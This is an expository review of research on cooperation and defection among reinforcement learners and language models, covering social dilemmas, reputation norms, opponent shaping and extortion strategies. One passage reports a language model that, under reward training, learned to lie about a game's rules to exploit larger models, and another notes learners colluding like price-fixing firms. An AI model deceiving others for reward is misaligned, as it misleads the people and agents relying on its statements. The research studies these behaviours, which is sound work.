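Suppose a partner's choice depends only on what the learner did in the previous round. With γ = 0.9, cooperating is better than defecting only if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating next time by more than 37 percentage points, because 0.9 × 3 × 0.37 is about 1, the reward a player gives up by cooperating. At the start of training both players act almost at random, so cooperating doesn't raise that chance and defecting is the better choice. Once both have learned to defect, cooperating still doesn't affect what the partner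 does, so neither has a reason to start reciprocating.

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with policy-gradient learners that remembered the last round. Each game had a 5 per cent chance of ending after every round, for an average of 20 rounds, and even began as if both learners had just cooperated. The learners could have learned tit-for-tat or "grim trigger", which cooperates until somebody defects. Yet cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs no longer formed a dilemma. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that people do find cooperative strategies in experiments with similar settings.

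Evolutionary models often predict more cooperation, and Lerer and Peysakhovich explain why. A few tit-for-tat players can spread through a population of defectors because each loses only once to a defector but gains for many rounds when it meets another tit-for-tat player. When one of two individual learners tries reciprocity, its only partner is still a defector, so it has no other reciprocator to cooperate with.

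Larger groups of deep learners, which replace the table with a neural network, can also end in mutual defection. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, placed 32 deep Q-learners on networks and matched each with random neighbours. Cooperating gave the opponent five times the reward that the cooperator gave up, and each learner saw its opponent's last action. On random networks with more than a fifth of all possible links, most runs ended in complete mutual defection. Sparse networks produced more cooperation, perhaps because a learner with few neighbours meets each of them more often and so experiences more of the consequences of its own behaviour.

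### Deep learners in resource games

In 2017, two studies examined the question in small video games instead of payoff tables. Both used independent deep Q-learners rewarded only for their own collecting or hunting.

The first study, *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), used a game called Gathering, in which two players collect apples worth 1 each and can fire a beam. Two hits remove the other player for a while. The attacker earns nothing directly from this but has all the apples to itself in the meantime. After 40 million steps of training, the players were aggressive when apples were scarce or when removal lasted a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone.

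In the second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase prey. When one catches it, each wolf close enough receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves hunted together more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when they could share the reward from further away. Some pairs found each other before hunting. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Self-interested learners did cooperate under these conditions, but in some of them the dilemma is weaker or has disappeared. When apples reappear faster than a player can collect them, the player has no reason to attack anyone. To see which cases were still dilemmas, Leibo and colleagues played policies from peaceful and aggressive training settings against each other and put the average rewards into payoff tables. Most of the Gathering tables that were dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. The Wolfpack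 tables also included stag hunts, in which cooperating is the best response to a cooperator.

Learners that gave more weight to future rewards (a higher discount factor) defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because an attacker benefits only later, by collecting apples its rival would have taken. A high discount factor therefore helps cooperation only if defecting has worse long-term consequences for the defector than cooperating does.

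The difficulty of carrying out each plan also mattered. In Gathering, aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and a larger neural network made players more aggressive. In Wolfpack, hunting together is the harder skill, and a larger network led to more cooperation. A payoff table can't represent this difference, because it treats both choices as equally easy to carry out.

Perolat and colleagues then put twelve learners into their apple game. At first the players moved almost at random, and the apples lasted. As the players got better at finding dense patches, they began to strip them. After about 900 episodes, the stock was collapsing in every episode, and at the worst point the players collected less than half as many apples as they had at the start.

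After about 1,500 episodes the harvest recovered, eventually to slightly above its original level. The players had learned to hit each other with a beam that removes a player for 25 steps, rather than to restrain their own harvesting. They did this at first when apples were scarce, and later in better times too. With some players always out of the game, fewer were harvesting at once and the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the players often used up the apples before the episode ended.

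In another version, only one of the twelve players could use the beam. That player kept the others out of part of the map and harvested it sustainably, while the others generally emptied the rest. When everyone had a beam but walls made areas easy to defend, the first player to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. Some of these outcomes would look successful if judged by total harvest, but they depended on exclusion rather than a norm of taking less.

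### Language models that start from human text

All the learners discussed so far began with random or nearly random behaviour, so they had to discover cooperation before they could keep it. A large language model, by contrast, first learns to predict human text, which is a form of imitation, and further training usually makes it helpful and fairly cooperative. Researchers can then train it with rewards to test whether these cooperative habits last.

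In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested this in three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. In the first, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player received 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator received 0. The researchers called the actions A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game.

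In the second game, Split No-Comm, two players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls without talking. Each kind of item is worth 1 or 10 to each player, and both can see all the values. Each player requests a number of hats, books and balls. If the requests for one kind of item add up to more than ten, the players split those items in proportion to their requests.

The third game, Trust-and-Split, adds conversation and private information. Each player secretly receives rock, paper or scissors, and there are ten coins to divide. A coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sends one message, then requests coins. If both ask for everything, each receives five coins, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. If the player with the losing hand asks for nothing, the other receives 100, an average of 50. Both would earn more over time by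 asking for nothing whenever they have the losing hand, but in any one round that means giving up 5.

The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The models played against themselves and learned by a policy-gradient method, with each player rewarded for its own payoff. The baseline was the average return in other games with the same hands or item values. Training changed only a small set of added weights.

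Every model ended up playing greedily in every game. In the prisoner's dilemma, all of them started above the level of mutual defection and drifted down to it. In the two splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while Llama and Gemma started badly and moved directly to greedy play. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to request as much as possible of every item, including items worth less to them than to their partner. In Trust-and-Split, they exchanged truthful messages about which hand they had but still requested all the coins.

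The prisoner's dilemma is the clearest test of whether cooperation learned by imitation survives, because every model cooperated to some extent in that game at the start. That cooperation disappeared under ordinary reward training. In the prisoner's dilemma, nothing in the training pulled the models back towards their original behaviour, and in the splitting games only a very weak penalty did. The result therefore concerns cooperative habits that a model starts with, and a continuing tendency to imitate might have had a different effect.

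Another comparison suggests that the rewards cause the defection. When each player was rewarded for the sum of both players' payoffs in Trust-and-Split, the Qwen model reached 49.9 out of a possible 50, so it could learn the cooperative strategy. But these cooperators were easy to exploit. Against greedy players, they earned 17.5 per round while their opponents earned 50.6.

Models that haven't been trained this way can be exploited too. Piche and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to play Trust-and-Split against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model that they kept fixed and ran with little reasoning. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to earn more at its opponent's expense, sometimes by lying about the rules. It would state that scissors beats rock, conclude that it valued the coins more, and ask for a larger share, which GPT-OSS-120B accepted. GPT-5 nano,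 another OpenAI model, was deceived in the same way in a single training run. Either model might have noticed the lie with more reasoning, since in one example GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't consider that its opponent might be deceiving it.

The experiments also included Advantage Alignment, a modified update that accounts for how a player's choices affect its partner's gains. The table gives the average reward per round when trained models played against themselves.

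| Game | Ordinary reward training | Modified update | Full cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2.96 | 3 |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | about 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

With the modified update, the Qwen models learned something like tit-for-tat. They lost only slightly to greedy players, earning 26.2 in Trust-and-Split against their opponents' 30.0, and they took some advantage of unconditional cooperators. When the researchers held one of these models fixed and trained a new self-interested learner against it, the new learner learned to cooperate.

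The method wasn't fully reliable. Two of the eight runs still became greedy in each of the splitting games, and one run was unstable in the prisoner's dilemma. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down. The update also requires the partner's rewards during training, which ordinary independent learners do not need.

Cooperation can also disappear for reasons that have little to do with incentives. In *After Cooperation Is Learned*, Hao, Yue and colleagues (2026) first trained two agents to copy a scripted cooperative teacher in a game about cleaning up pollution, then continued training them with rewards. In one setup, the part of the network that estimated future rewards could also change the features used to choose actions. Cooperation in this setup became more fragile when they multiplied all the rewards by a larger number, although this doesn't change which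 strategy is best. When they stopped the estimator from changing those features, cooperation almost always survived. These results depended on the optimizer settings. With some other settings cooperation survived in every setup, and with others it failed even without an estimator of future rewards.

Cooperation learned by imitation is therefore not always lost, and losing it doesn't prove that the rewards favoured defection. Incentives are still the better explanation for why Piche and colleagues' models became greedy, because this happened to several models in three different games, and rewarding the sum of payoffs had the opposite effect.

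### Is defection simply the correct solution?

A game theorist might object that most of these learners haven't failed, because defecting is the best choice for a self-interested learner in a single round of the donation game. Waltman and Kaymak set out a general version of this argument. Once two Q-learners have stopped changing, each faces a fixed environment, so Q-learning should find the best response to the other learner. If both have found it, they have reached a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing its strategy alone.

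The objection is right about learners without memory. They cannot make their cooperation depend on the partner's past behaviour, so mutual defection is their only equilibrium. In this case, the cooperating learners of Moriyama and colleagues, and of Waltman and Kaymak, are the ones making a mistake, although it earns both players more. The objection also applies to the exploitation of GPT-OSS-120B, because taking more from a fixed opponent that doesn't retaliate earns more. It applies to much of the aggression in Gathering too, where the payoff tables were mostly prisoner's dilemmas and the players saw only the current screen, so they could not remember who had attacked them earlier.

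This explanation fits the collapse in Perolat and colleagues' apple game less well. A player who showed restraint alone would mostly have left apples for others, so greedy harvesting may have been each player's best choice. But the collapse was a stage in learning rather than an equilibrium, because the players had not yet discovered that they could earn more by using the beam, and they changed their behaviour once they did.

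The objection is harder to sustain in repeated games with memory. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium there, but if future rewards matter enough, so are some pairs of strategies that cooperate and earn both players more. Stimpson and Goodrich, in *Nash Equilibrium or Nash Bargaining?*, argue that learning is usually a form of repeated play, which makes the equilibrium of a single round a doubtful standard. Lerer and Peysakhovich's learners could have used grim trigger, which is an equilibrium in their game, but they still ended in mutual defection. Each learner was responding correctly to a defector, so the failure lies in the learning process that led both to defect.

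The fixed length of the games does not seem to explain why the greedy language models defected. In theory it could, because defecting is best in the tenth and last round, when there is no future to protect. If both players will defect in the tenth round anyway, the same reasoning applies to the ninth, and so on back to the first. But Piche and colleagues found no difference when they trained with games of random length. And in the ten-round games, the newcomer that faced a reciprocating partner learned from its own rewards that cooperating was better for it.

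## When repeated meetings and reputation make cooperation pay

A self-interested learner can learn to cooperate with a partner that already reciprocates. Two learners who both reciprocate might therefore keep each other cooperating. Geng and colleagues worked out when this is possible for repeated meetings, reputation, and surroundings that change with the players' behaviour.

### A test for stable cooperation

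The test applies to a complete pattern of behaviour, which specifies an action for every situation a learner can observe. Geng and colleagues assume that everyone follows the pattern, apart from occasional exploration. They then check whether the prescribed action in each situation, including rare ones, yields strictly more reward than any other action, counting future rewards.

They prove that a pattern that passes the test is stable for Q-learners with a small learning rate. If each prescribed action is better than the alternatives by some margin, a small disturbance to the learners' tables doesn't change which action looks best. Everyone keeps behaving as before, so each learner faces a fixed environment, and ordinary Q-learning restores its estimates. The same test works for actor–critic learners. But the proof covers only small disturbances, so it doesn't apply to learners that start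 far from the pattern.

In a single round of the donation game, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. Learners without memory can nevertheless cooperate most of the time. Suppose two identical learners both rate cooperating slightly higher than defecting. They cooperate, and they update their estimate for defecting only when they explore. Defecting against a cooperator earns 3, so this estimate slowly rises above the one for cooperating. Both then switch to defecting and earn 0. They now update the estimate for defecting in almost every round, so it quickly falls below the estimate for cooperating, which has hardly changed, and both go back to cooperating.

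Geng and colleagues show that learners with high enough starting estimates settle into this cycle if the exploration rate ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 0.42 with b = 3 and c = 1. At ε = 0.1, the learners rate cooperating above defecting about 97 per cent of the time. Above the threshold, they update both estimates often enough to find out that defecting earns more, and they stop cooperating. This cooperation depends on outdated estimates, as does the cooperation that Waltman and Kaymak found. The rest of the analysis concerns conditions in which cooperating really is worth more to the learner.

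### Meeting the same partner again

When two learners play repeatedly and remember the last round, each faces one of four situations. The table shows what three well-known strategies do in each situation.

| Last round | Grim trigger | Win-stay, lose-shift | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Only the partner defected | Defect | Defect | Defect |
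| Only the learner defected | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Both defected | Defect | Cooperate | Defect |

Suppose both players use grim trigger and have just cooperated. A player who keeps cooperating gets 2 in every round, or 2/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 3 now and 0 in every later round, because neither player cooperates again. Cooperating is therefore better if 2/(1 − γ) > 3, which means γ > 1/3. In general, γ has to be above c/b. After any of the other three outcomes, the partner is about to defect anyway, and cooperating once wouldn't change what it does next. Defecting is then better, which is also what grim trigger does.

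Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last action if the partner cooperated and changes it if the partner defected. A player who defects against this strategy earns 3, then both players defect for one round and earn 0, and then both cooperate again. Over those two rounds, cooperating is worth 2 + 2γ and defecting is worth 3, so cooperation pays only if γ is above 1/2, or in general above c/(b − c). This strategy requires more patience than grim trigger because the punishment lasts only one round. If b is no more than twice c, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. *Symmetric equilibrium of multi-agent reinforcement learning in repeated prisoner's dilemma* (2021) had already identified win-stay, lose-shift as an equilibrium for sufficiently patient learners, and checked it with simulations in which the two players took turns learning.

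Tit-for-tat fails the test because a learner paired with a tit-for-tat partner does not learn to play tit-for-tat itself. The partner will copy the learner's current move, so cooperating means giving up 1 now and receiving 3 in the next round, regardless of what happened before. If γ is above 1/3, cooperating is worthwhile in all four situations, so the learner cooperates even after the partner has defected, when tit-for-tat would retaliate. If γ is below 1/3, the learner always defects.

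A strategy can pass the stability test and still produce very little cooperation when learners make accidental mistakes. At ε = 0.1, each learner takes the wrong action in 5 per cent of rounds. Two players using grim trigger cooperate for about ten rounds on average before one of them slips and cooperation stops. They start again only when both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes 400 rounds on average, so they both cooperate in only about 2.5 per cent of rounds. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift, the other stable strategy, normally cooperate again two rounds after a slip, and they both cooperate in about 82 per cent of rounds.

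With this much exploration, win-stay, lose-shift needs a discount factor above 0.65 instead of 0.5. Grim trigger is stable only at discount factors between 0.39 and 0.97, so it fails when learners are very patient. After cooperation has broken down, a very patient learner does better by cooperating, because if its partner also cooperates by accident, cooperation resumes.

Tit-for-tat matters more when learners choose between whole strategies instead of single actions. Geng and colleagues gave a population of actor–critic learners 100 strategies, each with its own probabilities of cooperating after a partner's cooperation and after a partner's defection. A strategy's reward was its average payoff against the current population. The learners began by choosing at random, moved to always defecting, then to tit-for-tat, and then to a more generous version that cooperates after about a quarter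 of defections. After that, cooperation stayed close to 100 per cent, although the most common strategy kept changing. Tit-for-tat can spread here because its users also meet each other, as in evolutionary models. But the learners were given the strategies, so they did not have to discover reciprocity one action at a time.

### Reputation among strangers

In a large group, players may never meet the same partner twice, but they may know each other's reputations. Geng and colleagues model a population whose members meet in random pairs and have a good or bad reputation. A learner knows its own reputation and sees its partner's with probability q. Otherwise, it treats the partner as good.

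The simplest norm is image scoring, under which a player becomes good by cooperating and bad by defecting. Suppose everyone cooperates with partners who look good and defects against those who look bad. A player who defects against a good partner gains 1 now, but its next partner sees the bad reputation with probability q and then withholds a benefit of 3. Cooperating is better if 3γq is more than 1, or in general if γq is above c/b. The discount factor γ therefore has to be above 1/3 if players always see reputations, and above 2/3 if they see them half the time. If they see them a third of the time or less, no discount factor is high enough.

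This result depends on the learners always defecting against partners who look bad and learning only how to treat those who look good. Without this restriction, image scoring would have the same problem as tit-for-tat. Cooperating with a bad partner means giving up 1 and earns a good reputation, just as cooperating with a good partner does. A learner patient enough to cooperate with good partners would therefore cooperate with bad ones too, and nobody would punish defectors.

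More detailed norms solve this problem by letting a good player defect against a bad one without losing its good reputation. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight such norms, known as the "leading eight". Under all of them, cooperating with a good partner makes a player good and defecting against one makes it bad. They differ in how they judge a good player who cooperates with a bad one, a bad player who cooperates with a bad one, and a bad player who defects against a bad one. Two possible judgements in each of these three cases give eight norms. Geng and colleagues find that the cooperative strategies for all eight are stable if γ is above c/b, players always see reputations, and they rarely explore.

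In these models, the designers supply the norm and the agents learn only how to behave under it. The leading eight norms also make punishment easy, because a good player who refuses to help a bad one keeps its reputation and the 1 unit of payoff it would have lost by helping. The second-order free-rider problem therefore doesn't arise.

### Why a good norm may not be enough

In Geng and colleagues' simulations, learners whose tables initially favoured defection came to cooperate under image scoring and under each of the leading eight. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, had much less success. They had ten independent Q-learners meet at random under "stern judging", a norm from the leading eight that counts players as good if they cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones, and as bad otherwise.

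When b was five times c, the norm barely changed how much the learners cooperated, whereas models in which players copy successful others predict about 70 per cent cooperation at that ratio. Even when b was ten times c, the learners' cooperation reached only about 40 per cent. Their discount factor was 0.99, far above c/b, so impatience doesn't explain the low cooperation.

Anastassacos and colleagues point out that mutual defection is also an equilibrium under this norm, and that the learners' early behaviour was too erratic to show the benefit of a good reputation. It probably also mattered that each learner saw its partner's reputation but not its own. That is enough information to follow the cooperative strategy, but it makes this benefit hard to learn, because the better treatment comes in a later round and nothing in the learner's state connects it to having cooperated. Geng and colleagues'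 learners saw both reputations and explored less over time, whereas Anastassacos and colleagues kept the exploration rate ε at 0.1.

Two changes increased cooperation. When two of the ten players were fixed reciprocators, who always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones, the other eight learned to do the same. Adding a pseudoreward for how well a learner's strategy would do against itself raised cooperation to as much as 75 per cent. The remaining failures occurred partly because some learners cooperated with partners labelled "good" and others with partners labelled "bad". Either convention would have worked if everyone had shared it. Learners did even worse when they also had to assign the reputations.

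A supplied norm helped more in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024). Pairs of deep Q-learners, each with 4 coins, played public goods games with various multipliers, which they observed with some error. With a multiplier of 1.5, the payoffs are those of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, plus 4 for each player. With a multiplier of 3.5, cooperating is in each player's own interest. Uncertainty about the multiplier reduced cooperation, but the supplied norm, a version of stern judging, increased it, even in the social dilemmas.

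These learners also saw only their partner's reputation, so learners can sometimes cooperate without seeing their own. Their training included games in which cooperating was the better choice anyway, which may have helped them connect good reputations with cooperation before they needed that connection in a dilemma.

In *Learning social norms of cooperation under limited observability*, Pires, Chiva Gil and Santos (2026) apply reinforcement learning to a central authority that chooses the norm. The players copy successful members of the population. The authority's reward is the share of players' actions that are cooperative, and before each choice it sees a sample of between 1 and 1,000 interactions.

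Larger samples generally led to more cooperation, but they made learning harder, because the authority could distinguish more situations and had to learn which norm suited each. More information didn't help when nearly all the players either always cooperated or always defected, because such players ignore reputations and changing the norm has little effect on them. This fits Anastassacos and colleagues' finding that a good norm worked much better once some players already acted on reputations. The model doesn't show that self-interested learners can cooperate without copying, because its players do copy and the authority's reward is other players' cooperation.

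### Surroundings that respond to behaviour

Players can also keep cooperating without knowing anything about each other if defection damages something they all depend on. Geng and colleagues study a donation game in which cooperating brings the partner a larger benefit in a rich state than in a poor one. The next round takes place in the rich state if both players cooperate, and in the poor state if either defects.

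Suppose the benefit is 3 in the rich state and 1.5 in the poor state, and cooperating always means giving up c = 1. If both players normally cooperate in both states, a player who defects once saves 1 now and receives 1.5 less in the next round. Cooperating is better if 1.5γ > 1, so the discount factor γ has to be above 2/3. In general, γ has to be above c divided by the difference between the two benefits. Unconditional cooperation can be stable here, unlike in the ordinary repeated game, because defecting leads to a poorer state with lower rewards even if no player punishes it.

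Players could instead cooperate only in the rich state. This requires less patience, because a single defection ends cooperation, but it has the same weakness as grim trigger. After one accidental defection, both players keep defecting until they both cooperate by accident in the same round.

Larger groups make cooperation harder to sustain, because each member has less influence on the surroundings. In a public goods version, the rich state turns into the poor one with a probability equal to the share of defectors, and it returns only if everyone cooperates. The contributions are multiplied by r₁ in the rich state and by r₂ in the poor state. If γ(r₁ − r₂) is at least 1, cooperation in both states is stable for groups smaller than

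r₁ + γ(r₁ − r₂)

With multipliers of 2.8 and 1.2 and a discount factor close to 1, the group-size limit is about 4.4, so groups of up to four qualify. In the simulations, cooperation emerged in groups of three and became less common as groups grew. The laboratory game with four players and a doubled pot would not qualify, because its limit is below three for any poor-state multiplier above 1.

### Getting from defection to cooperation

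All these conditions concern whether learners who already cooperate will continue. In the ordinary repeated game, mutual defection is stable in the same sense at every discount factor, so learners also need a way out of it. Geng and colleagues show by simulation, not by proof, that their learners can find one. When b was five times c, learners in the repeated game moved from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift. Their tables favoured defection at the start, but they acted at random at first because ε fell gradually from 1 to 0.01. The simulations therefore did not test learners who had spent a long time defecting against each other with little exploration.

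Chance can help these learners leave mutual defection. They average over a batch of experiences before each update, and a small batch can be misleading. In the earlier stag hunt, two cooperators earn 4 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone cooperator earns 0 while the defector earns 2. A learner in mutual defection rarely tries cooperating, so it estimates the payoff from cooperating using very few experiences. If the partner happens to cooperate in one of them, the learner receives 4, which can raise the estimate above the 1 it gets from defecting.

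Once both learners cooperate, chance is much less likely to drive them back to defection. They now have few experiences of defecting, but defecting earns only 1 or 2, so an unusual batch can't make it look as good as the 4 they get from cooperating. For a batch of size B and a learning rate α, Geng and colleagues derive switching rates that depend mainly on these factors:

from defection to cooperation: e^(−B/(16α))

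from cooperation to defection: e^(−4B/α)

Doubling the batch size squares each factor, which makes switching much rarer. In the simulations, learners with small batches soon moved from defection to cooperation, while those with large batches kept defecting. The formulas apply only to one-shot stag hunts in which a learner that rarely explores plays against a copy of itself. If the payoffs make cooperating too risky, noise favours defection. For the repeated donation game, the evidence comes only from simulations, not from a formula. Noise could also partly explain why Son and colleagues found more cooperation on sparse networks. In Geng and colleagues' simulations, learners in sparser networks had fewer experiences per update and began to cooperate sooner.

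Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2023) prove in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that learning leads from defection to cooperation in one special case. In this case, a Q-learner remembers the last round and plays against a copy of itself, with both players using the same table of value estimates. If the learner doesn't explore and its starting estimates are suitably high, it moves from always defecting to the cooperative strategy win-stay, lose-shift.

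For example, in the donation game with γ = 0.9, both players defect at first and earn 0, so their estimate of the value of defecting after mutual defection falls towards 0. Their estimate for cooperating after mutual defection started above 0, so it eventually becomes the higher one, and both players cooperate in the same round. They still prefer to defect after mutual cooperation, so they begin to alternate between cooperating together and defecting together. This alternation lowers their estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation towards 9.5. If their estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation started between 9.5 and 20, it eventually becomes the higher one, and they cooperate in every round from then on.

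Sharing one table removes the problem of the lone cooperator, because players who don't explore then always switch together. When the players do explore, the guarantee is weaker. They will very probably reach either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating pattern if the learning rate and ε are small enough, but in experiments with ε = 0.2, they never learned to cooperate.

Bertrand and colleagues note that earlier simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn used separate tables and still produced cooperation most of the time. The players in those simulations kept changing strategies but used win-stay, lose-shift most often.

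Cooperation between learners isn't always good for other people. Bertrand and colleagues call this cooperation collusion because the players could be firms that keep prices high. They cite a study of German petrol stations in which pricing software raised profit margins only where several competitors used it.

Zheng and colleagues map how much two separate learners cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma at each combination of learning rate and discount factor. The learners cooperate most when the learning rate is low and the discount factor is high, and they sustain this with win-stay, lose-shift. When the learning rate and discount factor are both low, they still cooperate to some extent. Elsewhere on the map, both learners defect. Near some of the boundaries between these regions, one learner earns much more than the other.

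The benefit in this game is six times what a cooperator gives up, so win-stay, lose-shift is stable at discount factors (γ) above about 0.2, whatever the learning rate. But the map shows that the learning rate also affects whether learners cooperate. With a high learning rate, a few unlucky rounds can outweigh the earlier experience that made cooperating look worthwhile. Stability can't explain the cooperation at low discount factors, because no cooperative pattern is stable when γ is close to zero. That cooperation may depend on outdated estimates, as in the one-shot game.

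*Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2024) also found the most cooperation at low learning rates and high discount factors. In one version of the game, the learners always ended up cooperating when the temptation to defect was weak and defecting when it was strong. At intermediate levels of temptation, the outcome depended on which actions the learners initially favoured. *Emergence of cooperation* (2026) found that learners with reputation feedback cooperated only when the learning rate was low and the discount factor was high.

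A low learning rate protects cooperation from a run of bad luck, but in Geng and colleagues' stag hunt it also makes the lucky accidents that lead players out of defection much rarer.

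## Learners that adapt to partners who are also learning

The Q-learners that escaped mutual defection did not take into account that their partners were also learning. In opponent shaping, a learner chooses its behaviour to influence what its partner learns. Despite the name, this can leave both players better off, because the partner may learn to cooperate.

In the donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.9, suppose a learner cooperates 30 percentage points more often after its partner has cooperated than after its partner has defected. The partner still does better by defecting, because cooperating is the better choice only when the difference is above 37 points. If the learner raises the difference to 40 points, the partner begins to learn to cooperate, but an independent learner's update does not account for this effect on the partner's learning.

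### Looking one step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the first method of this kind, known as LOLA. Each player's policy depends on a set of numbers, its parameters. If θ₁ stands for the learner's parameters and θ₂ for the partner's, an independent learner changes θ₁ to increase its own expected reward, V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner instead increases

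V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the change it expects the partner to make in its next update. This adds a term to the learner's update that multiplies two effects. One is how a change in the partner's parameters would affect the learner's reward, and the other is how a change in the learner's parameters would affect the partner's next step. In the example above, the learner gains if the partner cooperates more, and stricter reciprocity turns the partner's next step towards cooperation, so the extra term favours stricter reciprocity.

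Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation gave each player −1 per round and mutual defection −2. Two independent learners averaged −1.98, while two LOLA learners averaged −1.06, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. When a LOLA learner faced an independent one, both did better than two independent learners, but the LOLA learner scored higher than its partner (−1.28 versus −1.54).

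A LOLA learner needs its partner's rewards and parameters to predict what the partner will learn. It can estimate the parameters from the partner's actions, but this works less well. In the Coin Game, each of two players has a colour. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but loses 2 points when the other player picks up a coin of the first player's colour. Independent learners took coins of either colour. LOLA learners took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time when they had each other's parameters, and about 60 per cent when they had to estimate them.

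### Advantage Alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, developed a simpler update, the one that Piche and colleagues later used to keep language models cooperating. It uses advantages instead of parameters. An action's advantage is the difference between the total reward a player can expect after it and the player's average from that situation. The method takes an ordinary policy-gradient update and replaces the learner's advantage with

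own advantage now + βγ × (own past advantages) × (partner's advantage now)

The first term is ordinary learning from reward. The "own past advantages" are a discounted sum, γ times the last round's advantage plus γ² times the one before, and so on. This sum is positive if the interaction has recently gone well for the learner. The partner's advantage is positive if what just happened was good for the partner. The designer chooses β, the weight of the extra term.

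Duque and colleagues derive the product from a selfish aim and one assumption, that the partner more often takes actions it expects to bring more reward. The learner wants the partner to repeat actions that help the learner and avoid ones that harm it. It can encourage this by making sure that good results follow for the partner after helpful actions and bad results follow after harmful ones.

To see what the formula favours, suppose two players in the donation game choose at random in the first two rounds, with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. If the learner cooperates in the second round, it does 0.5 worse than average and its partner does 1.5 better than average. The last column gives the adjusted advantage of cooperating, and the adjusted advantage of defecting is the same number with the opposite sign.

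| First round | Learner's advantage in that round | Adjusted advantage of cooperating next |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +1 | +0.7 |
| Only the partner cooperated | +2 | +1.9 |
| Only the learner cooperated | −2 | −2.9 |
| Both defected | −1 | −1.7 |

The update makes cooperation more likely after the partner has cooperated and less likely after the partner has defected, which is tit-for-tat. Without the extra term, the last column would be −0.5 in every row. After mutual cooperation, the extra term outweighs that −0.5 only if β is above about 0.4. In 16-round prisoner's dilemmas, Duque and colleagues' learners came to play something close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also prove that, under technical assumptions, LOLA's update contains similar products of the two players' advantages.

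The extra term has no effect at a Nash equilibrium, because every action the players use there has an advantage of zero. It therefore preserves cooperative equilibria, but also the equilibrium in which both players always defect.

During training, each learner needs its partner's rewards to estimate the partner's advantages. Duque and colleagues recognised that this could be unfair to independent learners, so in a bargaining game they let every player see how much each item was worth to the other player. Piche and colleagues point out that the policy no longer needs the partner's rewards after training.

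A learner that uses LOLA or Advantage Alignment is still self-interested, since it helps its partner only to earn more itself. But it isn't a general-purpose learner, because its update includes the partner's payoffs and its designers built it to deal with other learners. The table shows how directly the update formula leads to reciprocity.

### Extortion

A player that remembers enough past games can also learn to shape its partner from its own rewards alone. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024), some agents remember a long series of games, while their partners learn independently and update after each game. The agents with long memories maximise their reward over the whole series, so they get credit for actions that lower their reward in one game but teach their partners something useful for the next. They never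 see their partners' parameters or rewards.

These agents learned to extort their partners. Extortion here means rewarding the partner just enough to make cooperation its best choice, while keeping the larger share. Press and Dyson described such strategies in 2012. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, one of them cooperates with these probabilities:

| Last round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
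|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 50% |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 30% |
| Both defected | 0% |

Over a long game, the extorter earns twice as much as its partner, whatever the partner does. The partner earns 0 per round if it always defects and about 1.14 if it always cooperates, so a self-interested partner learns to cooperate. The extorter then earns about 2.29 per round, more than the 2 it would get from mutual cooperation.

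Two of these extorters both earn 0 against each other, because each strategy guarantees its user twice the other's earnings and only 0 satisfies both guarantees. But either player could raise its earnings to 1.14 by always cooperating, so learning from reward now pushes both towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues observed this change when they trained agents to extort independent learners and then had the extorters play each other.

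They also trained agents in a mixed group, where each agent played both independent learners and other agents with long memories. Playing independent learners made extortion more rewarding than defection, and playing other long-memory agents made cooperation more rewarding than extortion. Even agents that began by always defecting learned to cooperate. In a group without independent learners, they kept defecting, because none of them could see a partner learn during a series of games.

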